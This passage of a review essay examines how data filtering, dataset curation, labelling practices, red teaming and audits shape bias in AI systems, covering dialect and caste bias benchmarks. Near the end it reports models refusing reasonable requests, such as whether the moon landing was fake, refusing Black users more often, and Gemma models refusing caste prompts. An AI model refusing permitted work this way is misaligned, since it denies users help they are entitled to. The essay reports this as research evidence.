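Toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it, which matters if a developer wants to use them for moderation. Strict toxicity filtering also lowered question-answering scores. Having less data may explain part of that drop, but the strict quality filter removed even more data and scores still rose slightly.

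Quality filters improved most test scores but increased toxic output. One reason may be that they remove a smaller share of harmful text than of text overall. Stranisci and Hardmeier's web-text filter removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that the toxicity filters and word lists had flagged as harmful, so the flagged share of the remaining text would be about a quarter higher (0.69/0.55 ≈ 1.25). Books may also contribute, because they score high for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of another collection, a model trained on the rest produced less toxic text. This cannot be the whole explanation, since removing the highest-quality pages from C4 also increased toxic output.

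Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the training text and to score the models' output. If the detector wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that has learned to avoid the dialect will appear safer.

Some toxic training text may help developers make a model less toxic later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, in steps from 0% to 25% of the data, and trained two models on each mixture.

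Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal space. They measure how entangled concept *i* is with the others by

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and medicine had a product of 0.8, for example, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from medicine. In a tiny test model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity could identify toxic text slightly better when the training data included 4chan posts.

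Without correction, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. Li and colleagues then steered them by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as they generated text. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none, but toxicity rose again at higher shares, and the researchers warn against using as much as 25%. Developers who release a model for anyone to modify also cannot be sure that users will keep the steering.

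Both experiments show that filtering changes a model's behaviour, but neither tested how well the models understand African American English or how they portray the groups that filters affect most. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on each of the two public versions of C4, using equal amounts of text, and comparing the models' responses to speakers of the dialect. The difference might be small, since the models in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* handled the dialect better than its researchers had expected.

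## Interviews and fieldwork with development teams and data workers

Longpre and colleagues found that developers who name their data filters rarely explain why they chose them, but an interviewer can ask. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had each built at least one dataset with fairness in mind. One of them described how quality filters remove African American and Hispanic American vernacular. Counting deleted pages could not have revealed that at least some people who build datasets know about this side effect.

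An output test can show that a system mislabels people, but not whether the team argued about the labels, who had the final say or whether anyone could have refused. Interviews let people explain their reasons, though they may misremember or try to look good. Fieldwork, in which researchers spend days or weeks watching people work, can reveal habits that nobody thinks to mention, but may not reveal the reasons for a decision. The main studies of data labelling combine interviews and fieldwork.

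Those studies concern computer vision, software that identifies things in images, and chatbots may differ. But developers seem to treat people who rate text similarly. Arzberger (2026) notes that developers who train models to follow human values routinely treat raters as interchangeable sources of "objective" labels, even though judgements about fairness depend on who makes them.

### Naming people in pictures

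Before anyone can label photographs of people, somebody has to write the list of categories and decide whether to include race, which races to list and how many genders to allow. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) trace such identity concepts to the tech workers who define them, and treat the resulting software as a product of those workers' positionality.

Outside criticism can be enough to change the categories without a change of team. Scheuerman (2024), in *In the Walled Garden*, recalls that Google began removing gender labels from its vision models after academics criticised the labels for excluding trans and non-binary people, and that other companies soon did the same. This case does not show whether a differently composed team would have left the labels out from the start or kept them because customers wanted them.

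Some curators in the study by Zhao and colleagues described using their own knowledge to make decisions. One, who worked on data for a South Asian country, said that fairness research concentrates on gender and race, but that race doesn't work the same way in that country as in America. The curator's background seems to have mattered here, since someone who knew only the American debate might have used American categories without questioning them.

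Zhao and colleagues report that other curators felt compelled to use categories they considered inadequate, even against their personal beliefs, because of practical constraints and the norms of their discipline. Two curators pointed out, for example, that medical data usually record gender as male or female, which erases many people's identities. Someone who saw only the finished datasets might wrongly conclude that the curators believed there are only two genders.

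The curators generally accepted that their own perspectives influenced their work. "There's this stuff we swim in that we don't really realize is even there," one said. But they could not say how much these perspectives had changed their datasets, and an interviewer cannot find out by asking more questions.

### Labels that come from the client

Much earlier research on labelling looked for the source of biased labels in the raters' own opinions. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) also studied the people above the raters. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Their 24 interviews included some with managers at three larger labelling companies and engineers at a Berlin firm that trained its software on labelled images.

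The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods and slums. Like the company in Sofia, it practised "impact sourcing", which means hiring people from poor and vulnerable groups to provide data services at very competitive prices.

Labelling began when a client turned its needs into instructions. Miceli and colleagues found that the interests and priorities of clients and managers profoundly influenced the labels, and that people in the companies largely accepted the client's categories as natural. They call this "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose a way of sorting the world that then appears to be how things are. A category that a client had picked for commercial reasons could reach the raters as a technical specification that did not seem open to dispute.

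Suppose a client tells raters to label every face in 1,000 photographs as male or female, with no third option. A rater who would have marked 50 of them "can't tell" has to guess. The finished dataset won't show which cases were uncertain, and an outsider may blame the raters for a narrow view of gender that came from the client's instructions. Hiring raters with different views would barely change the dataset, because the instructions give them no way to express those views.

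It is less clear how common this is. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional management over online platforms partly because a clear hierarchy would make it easier to trace a label back to a person. They also expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. Such companies are well suited to studying how a client's categories reach a rater, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often raters elsewhere have a real choice.

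### Where the instructions run out

For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images. The work involved identity concepts such as demographic categories and items of clothing. They found that the workers' positionality influenced both the images they collected and the labels they gave, although clients expected the work to be quick and objective.

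This account and that of Miceli and colleagues mostly apply to different moments in the work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scheuerman and colleagues found unintended results, including social biases, when a client's instructions did not deal explicitly with positionality. For example, if a client asks for pictures of "formal clothing" without defining it, one careful worker may collect only suits while another includes saris. The client gets whichever idea of formality its workers happen to have, and may not notice that there was a choice.

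The 2025 fieldwork therefore supports the claim that raters' backgrounds influence their answers when instructions leave an identity concept open to interpretation. It also supports part of the earlier account, because Scheuerman and colleagues describe wide gaps between workers' perspectives and clients' expectations, and treat the positions of the other people involved as relevant too. The client decides how many questions to leave to the raters, whose backgrounds then influence how they answer them.

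The evidence for the raters' influence is stronger when combined with the rating experiments. An observer who hears a worker justify a label by her own experience still does not know how someone else would have labelled the same picture. Sap and colleagues could make that comparison because they gave all their raters the same posts, although those raters were not working for a client.

Longer instructions would reduce the differences between workers but would also leave more of the judgement to the client. Scheuerman and colleagues prefer to accept that classification depends on who is classifying, rather than treat every such difference as an error to remove. They call this approach "positional (il)legibility".

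A client could also choose workers whose experience suits the material. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that a local person who knows the architecture labels pictures of buildings much better. But the people who commission data work are often poorly prepared to make such choices. According to *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), they hold naive or unchallenged ideas about who workers are and what they can do, and rely on improvised qualification tests that fail to respect workers' expertise. The paper recommends policy changes to how they design and manage tasks.

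Even a well-prepared client may lack the information it needs. Zhao and colleagues found that vendors, the companies that supply data workers, may refuse to disclose workers' demographic details or locations. Asking about certain traits may be illegal in some countries. One vendor's platform also made it hard for a curator to get feedback directly from the workers, who were most likely to notice that a category did not fit.

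### Professional training and the meaning of harm

Designers also bring their professional training to the job. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines how that training influences red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. The researchers interviewed 22 people in eight countries who worked with collections of prompts designed to make language models misbehave. Twelve had built their own collections and ten had reused existing ones.

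Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through a practically endless number of possible prompts for ones that work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues associate this approach with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. These participants cared about covering a wide range of prompts and about the attack success rate, the share of prompts that get a harmful answer. They were less concerned with labelling harms in advance. But somebody still has to define success, because a prompt that gets a chatbot to mock the dialect of the alarm-clock joke counts only if the person or program scoring the answers classifies mockery as harmful.

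The other two approached red teaming as a classification task of the kind common in language technology. One looked for hate speech, and the other for answers that contradicted each other over a conversation. They settled what counted as a failure beforehand, and measured success with scores such as F1, which combines a classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) with its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches:

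F1 = 2 × PPV × recall/(PPV + recall)

These measurement habits can hide harm. The moderation filter in the earlier example had a PPV and recall of 0.8 on both forums, so its F1 score was also 0.8 on both. A designer who checked only F1 would not notice that harmless posts on forum A were four times as likely to be removed as those on the other forum.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that disciplinary background shaped how people understood the task, but the connection looks looser in their own figures. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language technology, but only two took the approach associated with that field. Only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise, while 20 took the search approach. That approach may simply have been popular among people who had entered a new field at about the same time. All 22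 participants had a background in computer science, so the study provides no evidence of what a nurse or a lawyer would have counted as harm.

Regulation influenced at least one participant more directly. This researcher tested whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act, and mentioned safety and bias among the attributes the Act covers. Lawmakers had therefore already decided part of what the researcher looked for. Another participant, trained in machine learning, disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little technically. Researchers who share that view might pay less attention to harms that testers can find only by patiently rewording prompts, however important those harms are to users.

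### Budgets, deadlines and customers

When Zhao and colleagues asked curators what stood in the way of fairer datasets, one answered "Money?!" and laughed. The same curator had offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still had trouble recruiting them. The table shows four other cases in which curators could not build or publish the dataset they wanted.

| What the curator wanted | Obstacle | Result |
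|---|---|---|
| Several languages | No training data for some of them | A dataset in Spanish and Arabic only |
| Photographs from underrepresented countries | Too few people there to collect them | Fewer countries to choose from |
| Data from websites | Sites that barred automated copying or had no tool for it | Two years of downloading by hand |
| To release a clinical dataset | French privacy law | No release |

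An outsider might read the first two gaps as signs of a Western team's indifference. The curators had in fact tried to avoid them.

Clients can also limit fairness work by deciding whose problems are worth fixing. One curator described fighting with clients, who controlled the budget, over how well a model worked for groups with very little data. The curator described the clients' attitude as "why do I need to care about that last 1%?" For a product with ten million users, the last 1% is 100,000 people.

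Academic curators answer to reviewers instead. Several wanted to preserve disagreement between raters, and one complained that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". But reviewers may ask how often the raters agreed and take a low figure as a sign of poor data. This gives researchers who need to publish a reason to remove the disagreement that the dataset was meant to record.

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, found similar pressures in 26 interviews with software practitioners across 23 countries. Teams often gave fairness lower priority than the model's performance, delivery deadlines and missing features. Some practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy, and teams documented fairness requirements inconsistently. The paper's example of a requirement too vague to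 use is that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A programmer cannot test this without choosing a measure of fairness. Chouldechova's proof shows that the choice matters, but if nobody senior makes it, the programmer will have to, perhaps a few days before the deadline.

These problems appeared among junior and senior people, in different roles and countries, which suggests that ordinary working conditions cause many of them. But 26 interviews across 23 countries is little more than one per country, too few to rule out national differences. Practitioners also have a reason to stress deadlines and clients, because blaming a schedule is more comfortable than admitting a lack of interest. One curator, however, told Zhao and colleagues that people on the team never talked about whether a dataset had to be fair.

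People who object may have little power to stop a project. The anthropology blog CASTAC describes a Microsoft software engineer with over 15 years in the industry who felt like a roadblock to progress, caught between ethical concerns and the push to deliver products. The form of an objection seems to matter too. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, and found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers, while objections based on personal experience had a harder time gaining it. Hiring people from more varied backgrounds may therefore change little if colleagues most easily dismiss the knowledge that makes those people's contribution distinctive.

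### Systems adapted for local users

Designers' knowledge of their users had more influence in projects that set out to rely on it. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers eight non-profit services in education, health, farming and law. Seven operated in India, and some of those also operated in other countries. The eight included CataractBot, which served about 2,000 patients and worked in six languages, and ASHABot, which served about 5,000 health workers. The researchers interviewed ten AI developers and seven domain experts who worked closely with users and local staff.

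The developers adapted existing models in two ways. They altered the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on local speech or text, or they changed the system around it, for example by rewriting its instructions, supplying reference documents or translating questions before they reached the model. The domain experts told the developers what users needed, watched how the system performed in practice and helped define a correct answer. Users' literacy, age, gender and cultural norms also affected the design.

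Varuvel Dennison and colleagues conclude that people were more critical to safe and effective systems than technical expertise alone. This fits Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's expectation that different knowledge matters most when a team defines the problem. These teams, unlike the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, could decide what the system should do and consult people with relevant knowledge.

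Whether a service could grow beyond a pilot still depended on institutions with the authority to adopt it. Even a developer who understood farmers' questions well might need an institution's support to reach those farmers. In six of the eight projects, a technology company handled the technical work while a non-governmental organisation ran the service.

The researchers included only services that already had active users. This left out projects that consulted local experts and failed anyway, so the study cannot show how much the consultation contributed to success. Two of the four researchers had helped develop three of the services. Neither was interviewed, and a colleague with fewer ties to the participants conducted the interviews. The participants later reviewed summaries of their projects and largely agreed with them, but farmers and patients might have judged the systems differently.

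### Access to the companies

The teams behind the most widely used models are the hardest to study. Over three studies, Scheuerman spoke to 86 tech workers and spent more than 400 hours on interviews and observation. Recruiting for one study took about a year, even after he had made contacts in the industry. Posts on social media mostly attracted suspicion, and introductions from insiders worked best. He got access to one data company through an acquaintance from a workshop and spent a long time building a relationship with its chief executive.

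Many tech workers feared breaking their non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid them to discuss their employer's business. One woman who had left a company over ethical concerns had never talked about her time there. "The NDA is really the fear," she told Scheuerman. Others agreed to an interview but withdrew over legal worries when their companies became involved in a new controversy. The people with the most to say about a disputed decision may therefore be the least likely to appear in a study.

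The people who do take part in these studies are not typical. Scheuerman found research scientists easier to identify than software engineers, and many participants knew little about the history of their company's products. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, but only three accepted, and 15 of their 22 participants were doctoral students. Most of the curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues came from North America and Europe.

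Secrecy also makes it hard to trace a decision into a product. Contract workers usually cannot reveal which company they work for, and Miceli and colleagues signed agreements not to disclose confidential information about clients. A researcher may watch a rater choose a label and never learn which system was trained on it, and so cannot check that system's output for the effect.

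## Which harms are tested first, and what remains

Even without access to a company, outsiders can see which harms researchers test for and whether those harms decrease afterwards. If designers mainly fix the harms that somebody has measured, the choice of what to measure also affects what a model keeps saying.

### What researchers study

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years at four major venues. Of these, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias in words; 61 offered examples instead, and 94 relied on a formula or metric. Blodgett and colleagues had asked for clearer definitions in 2020, but only three papers in the sample cited that advice when they defined the term.

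Gender bias was a subject of 151 papers (80%) and the only subject of 58. Race or ethnicity was covered in 30%, age in 21%, religion in 19% and nationality in 13%. Ghosh and Wilson mention two papers on caste, a South Asian system of inherited social rank, as exceptions to the usual choice of subjects.

Convenience explains part of this pattern. Researchers often said they chose gender because large datasets already had gender labels, and some expected their methods to work for other biases too. A tester can swap "he" for "she" in a thousand sentences within seconds. Caste has no such pair of words, since people infer it from surnames, occupations, places and schools. Even within gender, 138 of the 151 papers considered only men and women, often because the datasets did.

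A harm can be well studied and still remain in products. Of the 189 papers, 163 introduced a new benchmark or debiasing method, but only 20 explained how a developer might apply the findings in a real system.

Ghosh and Wilson's review is incomplete because they searched by keyword, screened only the first 250 results at two of the venues, and could not count the tests that companies run privately. But Seth, Choudhary and colleagues describe a similar focus in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, writing that measurement has centred on identities prominent in the Global North, such as race and gender. Work on other cultures has its own gaps. Of the papers reviewed in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), 75% defined bias concretely, but only 45% gave clear moral reasons for their choices.

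Counts of the languages and countries that safety benchmarks cover are harder to find. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) says that developers follow American and European risk benchmarks that largely ignore caste, but it gives no figures.

### Companies named in an audit

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial programs that guess whether a photographed face is male or female. They used photos of members of parliament with a range of skin tones to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They sent the results to the companies privately, then named the companies publicly about two months later.

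For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
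| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

In August 2018, every product made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. The researchers had not shared the test photographs with any company, but the published audit contained enough detail to recreate the set, so some of the improvement may be specific to those pictures. Even so, the speed of the improvement is evidence against the idea that cameras record darker skin too poorly for such programs to work.

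The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Amazon's gap might have been 50 points a year earlier, in which case Amazon too had improved without being named. Kairos's founder had written that the issue resonated with him personally as a minority founder in the industry, yet the company's program misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. One company proves little about the influence of designers' backgrounds, but the founder's concern had not been enough to fix the product by the time it was tested.

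A later audit, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), checked whether the improvement extended to other tasks. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 people from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. It tested Microsoft and Amazon, which the earlier audits had named, and Clarifai, which they had not included. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

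| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Estimating age | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task auditors had publicised, but had large gaps on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what an audit covers.

However, estimating age is also harder. Amazon's estimates were within eight years of the true age only 58% of the time. Difficulty doesn't explain every gap, because Amazon detected smiles with 94% accuracy but still had a gap of almost ten points, and was least accurate for lighter-skinned men. The size of the age gap is also uncertain, because each group contained only 20 celebrities, and consistent mistakes about six of them would be enough to produce a 30-point gap.

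Better scores on one task are also weak evidence of better performance on related ones. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition programs on tasks that included judging whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white faces.

An audit of error rates can also distract from whether a company should offer the product at all. Raji and colleagues point out that gender classification excludes non-binary people and can reinforce stereotypes even when it is equally accurate for every group. Murray-Rust and colleagues give a similar example about websites that require real names. Researchers can measure whether such a rule wrongly rejects some groups' names more than others', but that doesn't settle who decides what a real name is or whether the site needs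 the rule.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Training a language model can remove the openly offensive version of a harm and leave a subtler one. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for this by adapting a sociolinguistic technique in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave language models texts in African American English and mainstream English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer.

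Take the alarm-clock joke and a mainstream version of it: "My alarm clock calls me every morning, and I have never called it back." A tester asks the model to complete "A person who says this is..." after each version. For an adjective *a*, the score is

log [P(*a* | dialect version)/P(*a* | mainstream version)]

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version of a text and 0.01 after the other version, the score is log 2 ≈ 0.69. A positive average over many pairs of texts means the model associates the word with the dialect.

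*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study in which models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race, but judged writers negatively when only their dialect hinted at it. The contrast was sharpest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. One possible reason is that raters can easily recognise an insult about a named group. A slightly low opinion of one writer's intelligence looks harmless unless the rater also sees how the model judges the same message in mainstream English.

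Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, ran a related test with 2,019 tweets in African American English and their paraphrases in mainstream English. Three models scored the texts from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The researchers showed the two versions separately or together, with or without naming the dialects. They measured the gap between versions with Cohen's *d*, the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

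When given one unlabelled tweet at a time, the models rated the dialect versions worse on nearly every trait. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness but below 0.2 for determination. Showing both versions together mostly widened the gaps, by an average of 52% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as hiring, where an employer might ask a model to rank applicants' messages.

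Kondapally and colleagues say that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found, but this was mainly true when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. When they saw one tweet at a time, naming the dialect reduced the gap in two of the three models. Hofmann and colleagues mentioned race, while Kondapally and colleagues mentioned only the dialect, and a model might have learned to avoid insulting Black people without learning to avoid insulting "AAVE". Some of the gap could also be a reaction to informality, since a paid paraphrase of a tweet is likely to be tidier than the original.

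The researchers then fine-tuned one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give both versions the same scores. The gap in scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which traits improved. The fine-tuning was less reliable when the model compared the versions directly.

All three models date from 2024. Haq and Saldías tested two models from 2025, but measured refusals, accuracy and tone rather than stereotypes about the writer. It is therefore an open question whether the leading models of late 2026 still produce stereotypes about people based on their dialect.

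### Caste

Newer tests cover caste. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) adapts BBQ, the stereotype test that Huang and colleagues used to compare constitutions. Its questions hint at a person's group instead of naming it. One person might have wrinkles and another smooth skin, or one might wear a janeu, a thread associated with Brahmins, the highest-ranking caste. If the model must then say which person is forgetful, the correct answer is "unknown".

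If a model names somebody in a share *n* of its answers, and a share *s* of those choices fit the stereotype, its bias score is

*n* × (2*s* − 1)

A model that names someone in 73% of cases, following the stereotype in 71% of those and going against it in the other 29%, scores 0.73 × (0.71 − 0.29) ≈ 0.31. This was the average score for the eight open models in the study. When the questions named the groups outright, the same models averaged 0.05. Irrelevant hints, such as owning a blue pen, rarely led them to name anyone.

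The table compares the open models' bias scores with the share of papers on each trait in Ghosh and Wilson's review. The last column shows the results after the researchers added safety instructions and five worked examples to the prompt. Its figure for age is an upper limit calculated from the caste score.

| Trait | Papers on the trait | Bias with hints | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
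| Gender | 80% | No average given | 0.01 |
| Age | 21% | 0.30 | Under 0.06 |
| Religion | 19% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Nationality or region | 13% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Wealth or poverty | No count | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Caste | Two papers mentioned | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Caste has the highest bias score and hardly any papers, but the other traits show no clear relation between bias and the number of papers. Researchers studied age slightly more often than religion, yet the bias score for age is almost three times as high. Vedula and colleagues report that gender had the lowest bias, but this is doubtful because three of the eight models scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on gender. Even if the other five had scored zero, the average would be about 0.13, which is higher than the score for religion.

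Ten people in India checked the hints about caste, and 100 people from various countries checked the rest. The caste questions also came from a different question set, which might invite stereotyped answers more strongly. Of the three commercial models in the study, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Those scores are less certain because each commercial model answered only 600 questions across all the traits.

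Caste stands out less in a different test, *IndiCASA* (2025), where higher scores mean more stereotyping. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 32.5 for caste and 33.0 for gender, while Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 17.1 for caste and 15.9 for gender.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested Grok, Gemini and Claude with everyday requests. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames such as Sharma, which are associated with dominant castes. When asked who was doing manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", a surname linked to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude also gave names, and none of the three objected to the request.

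Gemini also rewrote a professional introduction to remove its description of the author as Dalit, a name that many people from the most oppressed castes choose for themselves. Claude kept the word in one case and deleted it in another, while Grok usually kept it.

The audit does not report the number of trials, so these results are examples and cannot be treated as rates. In one comparison, Gemini gave "Sunita Kamble" a packaging company with a social mission and "Meena Sharma" a health-technology firm with venture capital, but the women's first names differed as well as their surnames, so caste was not the only thing that changed. Repeating each request a hundred times and changing only the surname would make the evidence much stronger.

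Some developers have paid attention to caste or to India more broadly. *IndiCASA* reports that Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion, which suggests that Google had trained them to avoid these subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a benchmark of difficult questions that experts in India wrote across ten fields. It tests knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on it and still assign the best jobs to people with upper-caste surnames such as Sharma.

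### Neglect, difficulty or scarce data

A harm may persist because nobody tried to fix it, because it is hard to fix, or because developers lack suitable data. A developer could separate these explanations by writing 1,000 corrective examples about gender and 1,000 about caste, with equal care, and fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each set. If both biases fell by the same proportion, neglect would probably explain why caste bias had lasted. If caste bias fell less, the developer could train small models on text containing different amounts of writing about caste, then repeat the fine-tuning. A larger fall in caste bias in the models that had seen more such writing would suggest that scarce data was the obstacle, while no improvement would suggest that the problem is hard for some other reason.

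*Sima AIunty* (2026), a study of how language models judge marriage matches between castes, proposes similar comparisons. One is to test the same model before and after training meant to align it with human values. Another is to leave out the evaluator's identity. The study asked models to judge matches as somebody from a traditional family of a particular caste, so they might have been playing a role rather than showing their own bias. But telling them to ignore caste did not remove the differences. In Llama, the instruction reduced the preference for matches within a caste, but the model still favoured castes closer in rank.

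Existing results suggest that caste bias can be reduced but is hard to eliminate. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reduced it in several models by adjusting their output as they generated it. In the experiment by Vedula and colleagues, however, the prompt that almost eliminated gender bias left more than a third of the caste bias. Every trait received the same prompt, so neglect alone would not explain the difference.

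Scarce data is plausibly part of the explanation for dialect, because training text contains little African American English. But filters helped create that shortage, so it is also a result of designers' choices, and neglect and scarcity are not always separate causes.

Researchers may also try to measure a harm and fail. Vedula and colleagues meant to include race in their test but dropped it because people did not agree on which hints signalled a person's race.

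The age of a test also affects its results. Developers have had years to train models against familiar questions about gender, while a new benchmark often gets attention because models fail it. OpenAI, for example, kept only IndQA questions that most of its strongest models answered poorly. A familiar harm may therefore look more thoroughly fixed than it is, and a newly measured one may look unusually hard to fix. Changing the form of a familiar test helps correct for this. When Vedula and colleagues replaced group names with hints, the open models' rate of correct "unknown" answers fell from 87% to 27%.

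Gender Shades comes closest to directly testing whether harms persist because they are neglected, since the audit put some companies under pressure and not others. A better test would measure ten harms in private, publish a random five and retest all ten a year later. If the published five shrank more, attention would explain the difference. But the researchers would have to keep quiet about five known harms for a year.

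### Which harms should come first

Testing takes money and staff, so people who agree that all these harms matter can still disagree about which to address first. Those who put discrimination first can point to people existing systems have already hurt. Raji and colleagues cite transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because facial analysis locked them out of their accounts, and note that companies were marketing such technology to the police. These harms can also be measured, and the progress made by the companies named in Gender Shades shows that pressure can reduce them quickly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate wants developers to treat caste as a core safety issue on the same grounds.

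Others put catastrophic risks first, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or that people can no longer control. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, counting past victims is a poor guide to priorities, because the precautions have to work before the first disaster. Nobody could correct an extinction the way a company can correct a biased product after an audit. However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a precaution has lowered the risk of something that has never happened.

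Much of the disagreement is about how likely and how near such a catastrophe is, and whether work on one problem takes resources from the other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want researchers to treat both as parts of one field. One practical reason to do so is that developers use the same data filters, ratings, written principles and red teaming for both. The bias tests also give people who work on catastrophic risks reason for concern, because a model that behaves well when a question names a group, and badly when it only hints at one, might be equally inconsistent about dangerous requests. But researchers in a shared field would still have to divide its budget between the two problems.

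Other critics think mitigation itself has done harm by making models refuse reasonable requests or lean to one side politically. There is good evidence of needless refusals. The standard model in Huang and colleagues' experiment refused to answer whether the moon landing was fake, and Haq and Saldías found that users who said they were Black were refused more often. If a model refuses any prompt that mentions caste, it also will not help a Dalit user who asks about laws against discrimination.

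The evidence that models overcorrect is less clear. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias score of −0.50 on questions that named people's regions and contained enough information to answer. Vedula and colleagues took this to mean that the model chose answers that contradicted stereotypes even when the text supported the stereotype. But if half of the correct answers had fitted a stereotype, the model would have had to get at least a quarter of these questions wrong, and its average accuracy across the six traits could have been no higher than about 96%. Its actual average was 97%, so the regional questions may have had more correct answers that contradicted stereotypes than fitted them.

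Political complaints have had more effect on what companies test. Critics of mitigation often cite the historically inaccurate pictures of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. In July 2025, a US executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, which gives companies that want government contracts a commercial reason to test for political slant. *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI measured 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. India has no binding requirement to test for caste bias, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, so developers there do not face comparable pressure.

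## Comparisons of finished models from different makers

Complaints that chatbots lean left, or that Chinese ones repeat their government's views, are about finished products, which outsiders can test. The quickest method is to give each model a political questionnaire and score its answers. Researchers have done this many times, but the answers are often unstable.

### The trouble with questionnaires

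In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues made the main criticism of testing models with political quizzes such as the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. These quizzes make a model pick from a list of options, which users rarely ask a chatbot to do, and a small change in wording can change its pick. Models also tend to favour certain positions on the list. Suppose a model has no leaning on a wealth tax but picks the first option 60% of the time. It will seem to support the tax when "agree" comes first and oppose it when "disagree" comes first. Röttger and colleagues recommended using prompts that resemble real requests and checking that the conclusions hold when the prompts are reworded.

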